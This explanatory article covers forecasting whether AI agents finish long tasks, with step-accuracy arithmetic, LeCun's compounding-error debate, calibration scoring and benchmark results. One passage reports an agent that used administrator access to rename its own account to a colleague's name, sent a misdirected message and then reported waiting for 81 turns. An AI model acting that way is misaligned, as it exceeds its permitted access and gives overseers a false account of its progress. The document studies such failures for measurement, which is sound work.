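# Predicting Whether an AI Agent Will Finish a Long Task from Its Step-by-Step Self-Assessment

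## Agents, steps and the question of predicting success

A language-model agent is a software system in which a large language model carries out a task by operating a computer. The model issues a command, receives the output and issues another, until it marks the task as finished or uses up its budget. People give agents tasks that take dozens or hundreds of commands, such as repairing a program or doing office work in a web browser. One bad command can ruin the whole task, and often nobody finds out until the end, which is why people want to predict the result while the agent is still working.

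There are two obvious ways to predict whether an agent will finish a long task. One is to measure how often the agent gets a single action right, then calculate how often a whole chain of actions should come out right (in the simplest version, by multiplying the chances together). The other is to ask the agent, at every action, how likely it is to succeed. Both methods depend on terms that the field uses loosely, especially "step" and "long", so it helps to start from an actual run.

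### A run from start to finish

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) prints several runs in full. In one, the task was a bug report for requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. If a program supplied the request method as raw bytes, b'GET', the library converted it to the text "b'GET'", including the b and the quotation marks, and the web server returned "404 Not Found". The agent received the bug report, a copy of the library's code and about thirty lines of instructions to enter one command at a time, wait for the feedback, reproduce the bug before fixing it and submit when satisfied.

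The agent searched for a file named sessions.py and got two matches. It opened the one that looked like source code, found that the first hundred lines did not contain the faulty call, searched within the file, and jumped to line 428, where the call was. It inserted a check that decodes bytes into text. Then it created a small script, filled it with the kind of web request that had caused the problem, ran it (the server returned 200, the code for success), deleted the script and submitted. The whole attempt took ten commands. The changed code then passed the benchmark's own unit tests.

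A *step* is one such action together with the observation it returns. The sequence of steps in one attempt is a *trajectory*, or *run*. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that passes its commands to the computer and feeds the output back. *SWE-MILE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, contrasts three scaffolds: SWE-agent, which has special commands for searching and editing; mini-SWE-agent, which offers only an ordinary command line; and Agentless, which replaces free exploration with a fixed sequence of locating, repairing and validating. With the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, Yang and colleagues solved 18.0% of a 300-task test set using their special commands and 11.0% using a plain command line. The "agent" whose success one forecasts is therefore a model plus a scaffold, and a success rate measured with one scaffold may not hold for another.

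*Success* here means that the result passes the test. The requests bug comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from Python projects. A solution counts only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking others. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo with SWE-agent solved 12.5% of the benchmark's 2,294 tasks. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, models have since improved from 40% to over 80% in one year on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller selection of the same kind of task.

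The guide also distinguishes the outcome from what the agent reports. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A test only approximates what the user wanted. In the requests run, the agent wrote its own conversion code although the library already had a function for the purpose. This makes the code harder to maintain, but no test detected it. Anthropic describes the opposite case, in which its model Opus 4.5 served the customer better by finding a loophole in an airline's policy, but failed the test as written. Some tests are also unreliable. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which a judge disagreed with the test's verdict in 1.4% of cases where people had written the checks for the purpose, and in 32.4% where the benchmark had taken them from the project's own code changes. A forecaster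 scored against tests taken from code changes will look worse than it is.

### What makes a task long

The simplest measure of a task's length is the number of actions the agent takes. The requests run took ten, while coding runs in recent experiments often take sixty or more. But an agent that works badly can take many actions on a short task. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 50 actions failing repeatedly at one part of a simple task. The paper therefore defines an *intrinsic horizon*, the smallest number of effective actions an ideal agent would need to finish. Counting actions can also understate the work done, since a single shell command may change hundreds of files.

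Peng and colleagues prefer to count required stages, the parts of a task that someone can check separately, and also to record how deeply the stages depend on each other. Renaming a hundred unrelated variables involves a hundred stages and almost no dependence. Moving a product to a new database layout may involve only four stages (the layout, the code that stores data, the interface, and the programs that use the interface), but each builds on the one before, so a mistake in the layout affects every later stage.

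Another measure of task length is human working time, the time a skilled person would need. "Time horizon" measurements use this unit to report the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. Human working time conveys the scale of a task well, but it does not determine how difficult the task is, because two tasks that take a person an hour can differ in how many stages they have, how much those stages depend on each other, and how quickly a mistake becomes apparent.

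*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses as its running example a run for which these measures differ widely. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Logged in as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 98 actions and 22 minutes, but the only events that mattered were its two changes to the outside world, the renaming and the misdirected message.

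### Three questions that sound alike

Suppose an agent halfway through a task outputs the number 80%. This could be its confidence that the current step is correct, its confidence that this attempt will succeed, or its estimate of how often agents like it succeed at this task.

The first two are easy to tell apart. In another of the SWE-agent runs, on the code checker pylint, the agent searched for the text "--notes", and the search tool rejected the dashes as an unknown option. The agent repeated the command, got the same error, and dropped the dashes on the third try. It had wasted two steps, but the run passed its tests. In a run on the algebra library sympy, the agent reproduced the bug, found the right class in a file of 3,389 lines, and scrolled through that file until its budget ran out. Each scroll worked as it should, but the run failed.

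Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, points out that long tasks can be completed in many valid ways, so several different actions may be right at the same moment and "the correct step" is not well defined. The final result is well defined, so Hathidara asks the agent for the probability that the whole episode will succeed, given everything so far.

That probability can be measured, but doing so takes many repeated runs. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) took failed runs of a coding agent built on the model Qwen3.6-27B and restored the computer to its state at intermediate steps. They let the agent continue many times from each of these steps and counted the successes. They call the result the *prefix value*. It starts at the agent's overall pass rate for the task and ends at 0 or 1. They also had four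 strong models read each run and mark the first mistake. For 66% of the marks, the chance of success did not drop at the marked step. In one run, it fell from 9 successes in 32 continuations to 0 in 32 at a harmless-looking file search, which someone grading steps one by one would have passed. With that search, the agent had turned to the wrong part of the program, and it never went back.

The third question can be answered without looking at a run. Shen and colleagues let their agent attempt each of 150 tasks eight times. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks and never on 28. For those 105 tasks, knowing the task was enough to know the result, so a forecaster could score very well on such a collection without looking at a single step. The pass rate depends on the agent as well as the task. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, succeeded every time on 14 of the same 150 tasks and never on 65. Watching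 a run should add run-level foresight, the ability to tell a succeeding attempt from a failing attempt *at the same task*. A good score on a mixed set of tasks is weak evidence of this foresight.

### Scoring a forecast

In an invented example, three forecasters each assign a probability of success to each of ten runs before its result is known. Four of the runs succeed.

| Run | Result | Overconfident | Constant | Rough |
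|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | success | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | success | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 4 | success | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 5 | failure | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 6 | failure | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 7 | failure | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 8 | failure | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 9 | failure | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10 | failure | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| **AUROC** (higher is better) | | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
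| **ECE** (lower is better) | | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Brier score** (lower is better) | | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The *base rate* is the share of all runs that succeed, here 0.40. The overconfident forecaster's average is 0.89, which is 0.49 too high.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, or whether successes get higher numbers than failures. It is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success has the higher number, with ties counting half. There are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs here. The overconfident forecaster gives the success the higher number in all 24, so it scores 1.0, the maximum. The constant forecaster ties all 24 and scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The rough forecaster gives the success the higher number in 12 pairs, a tied number in 10 and a lower number in 2, so it scores 17/24, or 0.71.

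*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, measures whether the numbers mean what they appear to mean. Sort the forecasts into bins, commonly ten of equal width, take the gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of runs. The overconfident forecaster has four runs at 0.95 that all succeeded (a gap of 0.05) and six at 0.85 that all failed (a gap of 0.85), so its ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.53. The constant forecaster put every run at 0.40, and 40% succeeded. Its ECE is zero, and it has learned nothing about any individual run. (With real data ten runs would be far too few, since a bin of four can only show success rates of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.)

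The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, with success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. It depends on both ranking and calibration. If a run's true chance of success is p and the forecast is c, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when c equals p, so the best strategy is to report the probability it believes. For a run with a true chance of 0.4, a forecast of 0.4 has an expected score of 0.24, and a forecast of 0.85 has one of about 0.44. Always forecasting the base rate scores 0.24 in the table, so a useful forecaster should score below that. The rough forecaster does, but the overconfident one scores much worse despite its perfect ranking.

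Bad calibration is the easier fault to repair. Anyone with a record of past runs can learn that this forecaster's 0.95 means success and its 0.85 means failure, and relabel the numbers. Relabelling can't help the constant forecaster, whose estimates are all the same. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. GPT-5.2-Codex judged finished patches written by the same model on 100 coding tasks, and its estimates were far too high, with an ECE of 0.42. Fitting a simple curve to the estimates reduced the ECE to 0.01. The AUROC stayed at 0.58, barely above guessing, because this kind of rescaling doesn't change the order of the estimates.

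### What a good forecast would be worth

The most obvious benefit of predicting failure early is saving computation. Failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones, and late steps take more computation than early ones because the model may have to reprocess the whole history each time. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, trained a small separate model to watch coding runs and stop those that seemed likely to fail. When set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, it saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of all tokens (the units of text that model users pay for) across four agents. A forecast has to be reliable as well as early because these mistaken stops discard good runs. For an agent that solves about two thirds of its tasks, a 5% rate means losing roughly three successful runs in every hundred attempts.

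Human reviewers' time is scarcer than tokens. Kaddour and colleagues suggest sending patches with low estimates to human reviewers and accepting the rest automatically. The property of the forecast that matters then depends on how the team chooses which patches to review. If it has time to read six of the ten invented patches and picks those with the lowest estimates, the overconfident forecaster's estimates lead it to exactly the six failures. If the team instead accepts every patch rated above 0.8, it accepts all ten.

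Forecasts could also limit damage, but this requires an earlier warning than saving turns does. In the run with the renamed account, a warning when the waiting began would have saved 81 of 98 turns, but the agent had already renamed the account and sent the message, and stopping it would have undone neither. To prevent that harm, the warning had to come before the renaming, within the first seventeen or so actions, when nothing had visibly gone wrong.

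## How step error rates combine into task success

Suppose an agent gets the first step of a task right with probability 0.9. If the first step is right, it gets the second right with probability 0.8, and if both are right, it gets the third right with probability 0.95. The chance of three correct steps is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68. For a task of n steps the calculation is

P(all n steps correct) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

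where pₜ is the *step accuracy* at step t, the probability that this step is correct given that all the earlier ones were. Mathematicians call this the chain rule of probability. It is exact, and it holds however strongly the steps influence each other, because each factor already takes the earlier steps into account.

Under the *multiplication rule*, an agent's predicted success rate on a task is the product of its accuracies at each step. If every step has the same accuracy p, the predicted success rate over n steps is pⁿ. This falls to one half at 69 steps when p = 0.99, and at 693 steps when p = 0.999.

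### Why small gains in step accuracy matter

To find the length H at which success falls to a chosen rate s, set pᴴ = s and take logarithms of both sides, which gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) state this formula as Proposition 1 of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Some values, rounded up to whole steps:

| Step accuracy | Success below 80% at | Success below 50% at | Success rate on 100 steps |
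|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3 steps | 7 steps | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 5 steps | 14 steps | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 23 steps | 69 steps | 37% |
| 0.999 | 224 steps | 693 steps | 90% |

When p is close to 1, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon. The same small increase in p adds far more steps when the agent is already accurate. Raising p from 0.900 to 0.901 adds less than a tenth of a step to the 50% horizon, while raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 adds nearly 8 steps and raising it from 0.998 to 0.999 adds about 347.

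Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that tests made of short questions can make progress seem to be slowing when it isn't. Doubling the horizon from 64 to 128 steps requires raising step accuracy from 98.9% to 99.5%, a gain that would hardly show on a chart of test scores.

The same sensitivity makes forecasting harder. Suppose someone checks 1,000 steps and finds 10 errors. The best estimate of p is 0.99, but the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the 50% horizon could be anywhere from 38 to 144 steps. Even if the multiplication rule held exactly, forecasting long tasks with it would require a very large sample of steps.

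### LeCun's argument against language models

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the formula famous in March 2023, when he used it at a New York University debate to argue that *autoregressive* language models were doomed. These are models that write one token at a time, predicting each from the text so far. A later version of his slide, in LeCun's *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), defines e as the probability that a token leads outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially, and the slide calls this unfixable without a major redesign. In posts about the debate, which the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, he granted that training can make e smaller but held that it cannot remove the problem. An attendee's *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023) records his prediction that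 nobody in their right mind would use such models five years later. (The same notes mention that adding a planner or a chain of thought could solve the problem.)

LeCun has since been more explicit about assuming that errors are independent. He calls this "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from 2024. By September 2025 the slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

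The assumption that the error rate stays constant from token to token is harder to justify than the assumption of independence. If eₜ is the chance that token t takes the answer out of the set of correct answers for good, then by the chain rule the chance of a correct answer is exactly the product of the factors (1 − eₜ), even without independence. If eₜ started at 2% and fell smoothly, halving every ten tokens, about 74% of answers would stay correct however long they grew.

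Counting the visible mistakes in a text also doesn't give e, because an agent can still reach a correct answer after many of them. If a coding run of 50,000 tokens succeeds 80% of the time, the formula implies about one fatal token in 220,000. The pylint run described earlier contained two bad commands and still passed its tests, so fatal errors must be much rarer than errors overall.

A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* made a similar reply early on. A model that reasons in writing can correct a wrong answer, so the probability of error can go down as well as up. Another commenter replied that a second worry remains, because as a model's own output fills its context, it works from text less and less like the human text it learned from. In that case p would fall during a run, and Sinha and colleagues later found such a fall in experiments.

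A different defence appeals to the chain rule, which guarantees that some token-by-token predictor can reproduce any distribution of texts. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that this guarantee concerns only what such a model could express and leaves open how often a trained one goes wrong. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra but asks whether real systems behave that way, especially those with a program that checks their output and lets them try again.

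Using pⁿ to forecast an agent's success assumes that every step is required, accuracy is constant, errors are independent and nothing is repaired. Each assumption can fail, and the forecast can then be too high or too low. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

### Steps that do not have to be right

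If only k of the n steps have to be right, the success rate is pᵏ. An agent with a step accuracy of 0.98 has a 30% chance of getting 60 steps right, but a 67% chance if only 20 of them matter.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, make this the centre of their reply to LeCun. They divide tokens into a few key ones, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and a large remainder that grammar and context almost determine. Their formula is

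P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where k is the number of key tokens and e_non is close to zero. They cite an estimate that about 9% of tokens are key. With a 1% error rate on key tokens and none on the rest, a text of 1,000 tokens would be correct about 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token carried that risk.

But if k is always 9% of n, success still decays exponentially, though about eleven times more slowly. The decay is slower than exponential only if k grows more slowly than n. If k grows with the logarithm of n, success falls as a power of n, and if k stops growing, success levels off. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that k grows more slowly than n, but they say nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

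Whether a step is required also depends on the grader. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed 72.7% of twenty-part chains, although multiplying the per-part success rates predicted about 35%. Part of the gap may be because the test for a whole chain skips some of the intermediate checks.

### Tasks of mixed difficulty

Accuracy can vary within a task or between tasks, and these have opposite effects on a forecast made from the average.

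When accuracy varies between the steps of a task, the chance of success is lower than the average accuracy predicts. For example, a task might have 59 easy steps with an accuracy of 0.999 and one hard step with an accuracy of 0.5. The average is 0.991, which predicts 57% success over 60 steps. The actual chance of success is 0.999⁵⁹ × 0.5, or 47%, because the hard step alone halves it.

Variation in step accuracy between tasks raises the average success rate, often by a lot. Suppose the agent's step accuracy is 1.00 on half the tasks and 0.95 on the other half. If we use the average of 0.975 for every task, the predicted success rate on 60-step tasks is 0.975⁶⁰, or about 22%. The actual rate is 52%, because the agent completes all of the first half and 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, of the second half. At 200 steps, the predicted rate drops to 0.6%, while the actual rate is still 50%.

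A collection like this can also make the agent appear to improve during a run. At the first step, 2.5% of all runs fail. After 60 steps, nearly all the runs on hard tasks have failed, about 96% of the surviving runs are on easy tasks, and the failure rate at the next step is only 0.2%. The *hazard*, the chance of failing in the next unit of work given no failure so far, has fallen by a factor of eleven, even though no individual run became less likely to fail at its next step. We therefore can't conclude from a falling hazard in pooled data that agents become more reliable as they work.

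### Errors that come together

The chain rule requires each step's accuracy given that all earlier steps were correct. Measuring accuracy over all steps, including those made after a mistake, is easier, and Sinha and colleagues define step accuracy this way in their experiments. The two measures are equal when errors are independent, but otherwise multiplying the all-step accuracies can make the forecast too low or too high.

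If an agent gets each of two steps right in 90% of runs, it gets both right in 81% of runs when the errors are independent, 90% when they always occur in the same runs, and 80% when they never do. Over 60 steps, each right in 99% of runs, the success rate is 55% if the errors are independent. If they are not, it could be as low as 40%, when no run contains more than one error, or as high as 99%, when all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs.

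Real agents' errors tend to cluster. In labelled software engineering runs, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that a step was wrong 40.4% of the time right after an incorrect step, but only 3.0% of the time right after a correct one. For agents operating a computer's ordinary interface, the rates were 58.1% and 5.3%. If the software engineering rates held throughout a run, the overall error rate would settle near 4.8%. Someone who multiplied that rate over 30 steps would expect 23% of runs to be free of errors. The chain rule uses the 3.0% and gives 40%. (Part of the clustering may come from mixed difficulty, since a mistake is also a sign that the task is a hard one.)

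*Beyond pass@1* (2026) makes a sign error in deriving its claim that positively correlated errors push task success below the product of the step success rates. Correlation does make the number of errors per run more variable, as the paper shows. But if the average number of errors stays fixed, more variation usually means that errors are concentrated in some runs and more of the others have none. For example, if two steps are each right 90% of the time and the covariance between their errors is 0.05, both are right in 86% of runs, while the paper's formula gives an upper limit of 78%.

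Positive dependence can still reduce task success when one error makes the next more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which each earlier error adds to the chance of a new one, so the failure rate grows by a constant factor per step. The paper presents the model as qualitative and does not fit it to data. This dependence does not change the chance of an error-free run, because such a run has no earlier error to make others more likely. It lowers success only for agents that could otherwise have finished the task despite their first mistake.

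### Errors that the agent repairs

A test of a software task usually checks the final state of the code, so an agent can make a wrong edit at step 10, undo it at step 20 and pass. Some theoretical work, such as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

A simple model that allows for repair has three states: on track, in error and failed. At each step on track, the agent makes an error with probability q. At each step in error, it gets back on track with probability r, fails permanently with probability b, and otherwise stays in error.

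Suppose an agent that is on track makes an error with probability q = 0.02 per step, and an agent in error recovers with probability r = 0.18 per step or fails permanently with probability b = 0.02. If every error were fatal, half of all runs would have failed after about 34 steps. With recovery, the agent works for 50 steps on average before making an error and then spends an average of 5 steps in error, so one cycle takes 55 steps. It recovers from r/(r + b) = 90% of errors, so one cycle in ten ends in failure and a run lasts 550 steps on average. Multiplying by ln 2 shows that half of all runs will have failed after about 380 steps, eleven times as many as without recovery, although the agent is just as likely to make an error at each on-track step. Some surviving runs are in error at any given moment, so if the agent must be on track when it stops, the success rate falls to one half at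 about 330 steps.

Miranda proposes fitting this sort of model against the exponential curve. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses recorded agent runs to build a larger version with several working states and two final ones, success and failure.

Those invented rates assume much more recovery than one recent measurement found. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small model, later recovered from 18.74% of its erroneous steps on two tool-use benchmarks, as judged by GPT-5.6 Terra. That figure corresponds to r/(r + b), the share of errors eventually repaired, not to r itself. Using it in place of the invented 90%, with everything else the same, cuts the half-life from about 380 steps to about 48.

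Real runs also don't divide neatly into the three states. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 agent runs that contained errors. The agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. Recovery may be more common on easy tasks, which could explain part of the difference. Some runs succeeded without any recovery, so unrepaired errors are often harmless, and 40% of the runs with complete recovery still failed. Forecasting success from a repair rate therefore requires knowing which errors affected the result, which a count of errors and repairs doesn't show.

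## Testing whether long tasks fail as often as their parts predict

The assumptions behind the multiplication rule are hard to check one at a time, but a simple experiment can test the rule as a whole. An evaluator runs the agent on each part of a long task separately, multiplies the success rates, and compares the product with how often the same agent completes the whole task.

Peng and colleagues proposed this as a standard test in July 2026 because raw results on long tasks are ambiguous. An agent may succeed less often on longer tasks because more parts have to go right, because the parts are harder, or because its earlier work interferes with its later work. Multiplying the parts' success rates shows how large the decline should be if only the number of parts has changed.

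### Measuring the gap

The tester divides a task into stages that have their own pass conditions, such as finding a bug, changing the data model, updating the interface and passing the integration tests. For each stage the tester prepares a *checkpoint*, a saved state in which all the earlier stages are complete and correct. The same agent, with the same model, tools and scaffold, attempts each stage many times from its checkpoint. If it passes stage i with probability qᵢ, the product of these rates is the predicted success rate on the whole task, P_expected. The agent then attempts the whole task from the beginning, which gives P_observed. The *horizon residual* is

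Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed).

The residual is zero when the agent fails the whole task as often as its parts predict. It is positive when the agent fails more often, so the rule overestimates its chance of success, and negative when the rule underestimates it.

Peng and colleagues describe a coding agent that must make four independent repairs and succeeds at each one 80% of the time. The rule predicts that it will complete all four in 0.8⁴ = 41% of attempts. If it does so in only 10%, the residual Γ is ln(0.41/0.10) = 1.41, and the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted. Γ is also the sum of one term per stage, ln(qᵢ/rᵢ), where rᵢ is the rate at which full runs pass stage i after passing all the earlier ones. Terms of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 would mean that most of the shortfall appears at the second and third repairs, although an earlier edit may have caused it.

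The test needs a lot of data. With 50 attempts at each repair and 50 at the whole task, the paper's approximate formula gives a 95% interval for Γ from about 0.5 to 2.3, so the agent's success rate on the whole task could be anywhere from 1.7 to almost 10 times lower than its parts predict. Nearly all of that uncertainty arises because only five full runs succeeded.

We learn little from the comparison when success is even rarer. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in business software, uses pᴺ to explain why agents pass many of a task's 10 to 20 checks but complete almost no tasks. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 dated a bill 19 March instead of 20 March and failed the task with a score of 0.80. The rule predicts near-zero success here, but so would a theory in which each mistake makes the next one more likely.

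Early results suggested that the rule overestimated success. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) joined pairs of school maths questions so that the second needed the numerical answer to the first. Most models solved fewer pairs than the product of their accuracies on the two questions predicted, and the shortfall was larger for small models. *R-Horizon* (2025) found that the shortfall grew as more problems were chained together, partly because models often stopped after answering some of them. Both papers tested language models answering questions, but recent experiments with agents have found success rates both above and below the rule's predictions.

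### When the grader checks only some of the parts

*APIFlow-Bench*, from August 2026, found that agents completed long tasks far more often than the rule predicts. Its tasks are chores on simulated web services. In one, a nightly request for a data reading fails because an access token has expired, and the agent has to renew the token, fetch the reading and report it with its reference number. The developers joined up to 20 such subtasks into a chain and also tested each subtask separately. Nineteen models attempted each chain and each subtask five times.

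GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of separate subtasks on average. Raising that rate to the 20th power predicts that it would complete 35% of 20-part chains, but it completed 72.7%. A more careful calculation for all 19 models multiplies the pass rates separately for each model and service before averaging. It leaves out two of the eleven services, in which no model ever completed a 20-part chain. In the other nine, the predicted completion rate for 20-part chains was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%. For two-part chains, the predicted and actual rates were both about 84%, and the gap widened as the chains got longer.

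However, an agent can pass a 20-part chain without succeeding at all 20 parts. The instructions give one goal, centred on the last subtask. The grader checks the final answer, the final state and only the earlier results that later work depends on, and the developers deliberately made such dependencies sparse. Successful runs took a median of 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask, so many subtasks evidently needed no work of their own. In the nine services, GPT-5.5 passed 88.9% of the 20-part chains, close to the 90% that the rule predicts for two required parts (0.949²).

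The failures also cluster more than they would if the twenty subtasks failed independently. Of the 219 failed runs on 20-part chains in the nine services, about 170 came from two services, where agents usually left the service in the correct state but gave a final answer that the grader rejected. In the other seven, the models passed about 92% of 20-part chains, almost exactly their success rate on single subtasks. The paper offers a second explanation, that a model that handles the early subtasks of a run tends to handle the later ones too. Measuring how much each explanation contributes would require grading every subtask in the chain.

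In the two excluded services, the rule greatly overestimated success on the longest chains, whereas it had greatly underestimated success on the other chains in the benchmark. None of the 19 models completed these longest chains, although a reference solution passed and a weaker model had solved each subtask separately at least three times in ten. The grader checked intermediate steps that the shortened instructions did not mention, and the paper leaves open whether the missing instructions or the difficulty of the chains caused the failures.

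Results can also depend on when the grader checks the work. *ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) joined desktop tasks into 347 chains of two to four tasks each. When the agent received all the tasks in one prompt, the grader checked them together at the end. When it received them one at a time, the grader checked each task immediately, so later damage could not undo an earlier pass. Three of the four models completed more chains when they received tasks one at a time, although getting instructions in smaller portions may also have helped. The best completion rate in either version was 31%.

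### When the number of parts is a guess

*Beyond pass@1* (March 2026) concludes that success falls faster than the rule predicts. It covers 23,392 attempts by ten open-weight models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.5. The 396 tasks are grouped by how long a person would need: short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30 minutes), long (30 to 120 minutes) and very long (at least 120 minutes).

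The paper uses a model's success rate on short tasks to predict its rate on longer ones. It squares the short-task rate for medium tasks and raises it to the fourth power for long tasks, assuming that long tasks take about four times as many steps. This is an indirect test, because the long tasks are not made up of the short ones and so have no parts with measured success rates to multiply. Mistral Nemo passed 53.5% of short tasks, which predicts 28.6% for medium tasks, but it passed only 12.1% of them. For Qwen3 30B, the prediction for long tasks was 33.0% and the result was 22.2%.

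Repeating the calculation for all ten models gives a different result from the paper's two examples. On medium tasks, six models did worse than predicted, one of them by less than a percentage point. On long tasks, only Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air did worse, and GLM's shortfall (81% predicted, 79% observed) is well within the margin of error. Mistral Small 3.2 passed 62.6% of long tasks, more than twice the predicted 29.5%. The ten models also did slightly better on average on very long tasks (52.1%) than on long ones (50.5%), although multiplying by more step accuracies can never raise the predicted pass rate.

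The conclusion therefore depends on the exponent, which is a guess. If long tasks took 5.4 times as many steps as short ones instead of four times, the rule would predict Qwen3 30B's result exactly. Human time is a poor guide to this ratio. According to the paper, a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a programming task of the same duration needs 15 to 25. The average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 on short programming tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks. The benchmark includes an estimated number of tool calls for every task, and a baseline built on those estimates would have been a better test.

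Resource limits may also have lowered the results on long tasks. Each attempt had a budget of 120,000 input tokens, and the software stopped any agent that made the same call three times within six steps. An agent on a long task has more chances to hit either limit.

*Beyond pass@1* and *APIFlow-Bench* report opposite results, but both attribute them to positively correlated errors. As the previous section showed, if the error rate at each step stays the same, this correlation normally raises the success rate, which fits the result of *APIFlow-Bench*.

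One can sometimes find departures from the rule without knowing how many parts a task has. *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (2023) tested web agents on 50 combinations of simple tasks. The success rate of agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell from 94.0% on the simple tasks to 24.9% on the combinations, which the rule would predict if each combination had about 22 parts. For models that the researchers had fine-tuned on the simple tasks, the rate fell from 85.4% to 54.8%, which the rule would predict for about four parts. Both groups attempted the same combinations, so the rule can't be right for both.

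### When the agent inherits its own work

Bug fixing in a real project gives a more natural set of parts, because programmers fix bugs one after another in the same code. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 100 chains of related bugs from 54 Python projects. Nearly all the chains were three bugs long. In one condition, the agent started each bug with code in which the project's developers had correctly fixed all the earlier ones. In the other, it started with the code its own earlier attempts had left. Each bug began a new conversation, so only the code carried over.

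Agents working through a chain on their own code completed almost as many chains as the rule predicts, although they fixed fewer individual bugs. Their average accuracy per bug was 36.5%, compared with 58.9% when they were given correct code. With correct code, agents solved every bug in 20.0% of chains. This figure directly estimates the rule's prediction because each bug was a separate run from a clean start. On their own code, agents completed 17.0% of chains, and a few combinations of model and set-up completed more than they did with correct code.

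The two comparisons differ because accuracy per bug includes attempts made after the chain has already failed. On its own code, GPT-5.5 solved 62.5% of first bugs, 40.5% of second bugs and 28.2% of third bugs. Multiplying these gives 7%, but it completed about 23% of chains. GPT-5.5 must therefore have solved the third bug at least half the time when it had solved both earlier ones, and at most 13% of the time otherwise. The third bugs were not especially hard, since it solved 76% of them on correct code. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) proves a general limit on how far the product of average step accuracies can be from the true success rate. The limit depends on how strongly the errors at different steps are correlated.

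The choice of chains also affects the comparison. Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, solved more than half of the bugs with correct code, so many chains may contain two solvable bugs and one hard one. As the previous section showed, averaging over parts of unequal difficulty makes the forecast too high. This may explain why GPT-5.5's accuracies with correct code multiply to 33%, although it solved every bug in only about 24% of chains. To avoid this error, Peng and colleagues recommend multiplying the parts' success rates within each task, then averaging across tasks.

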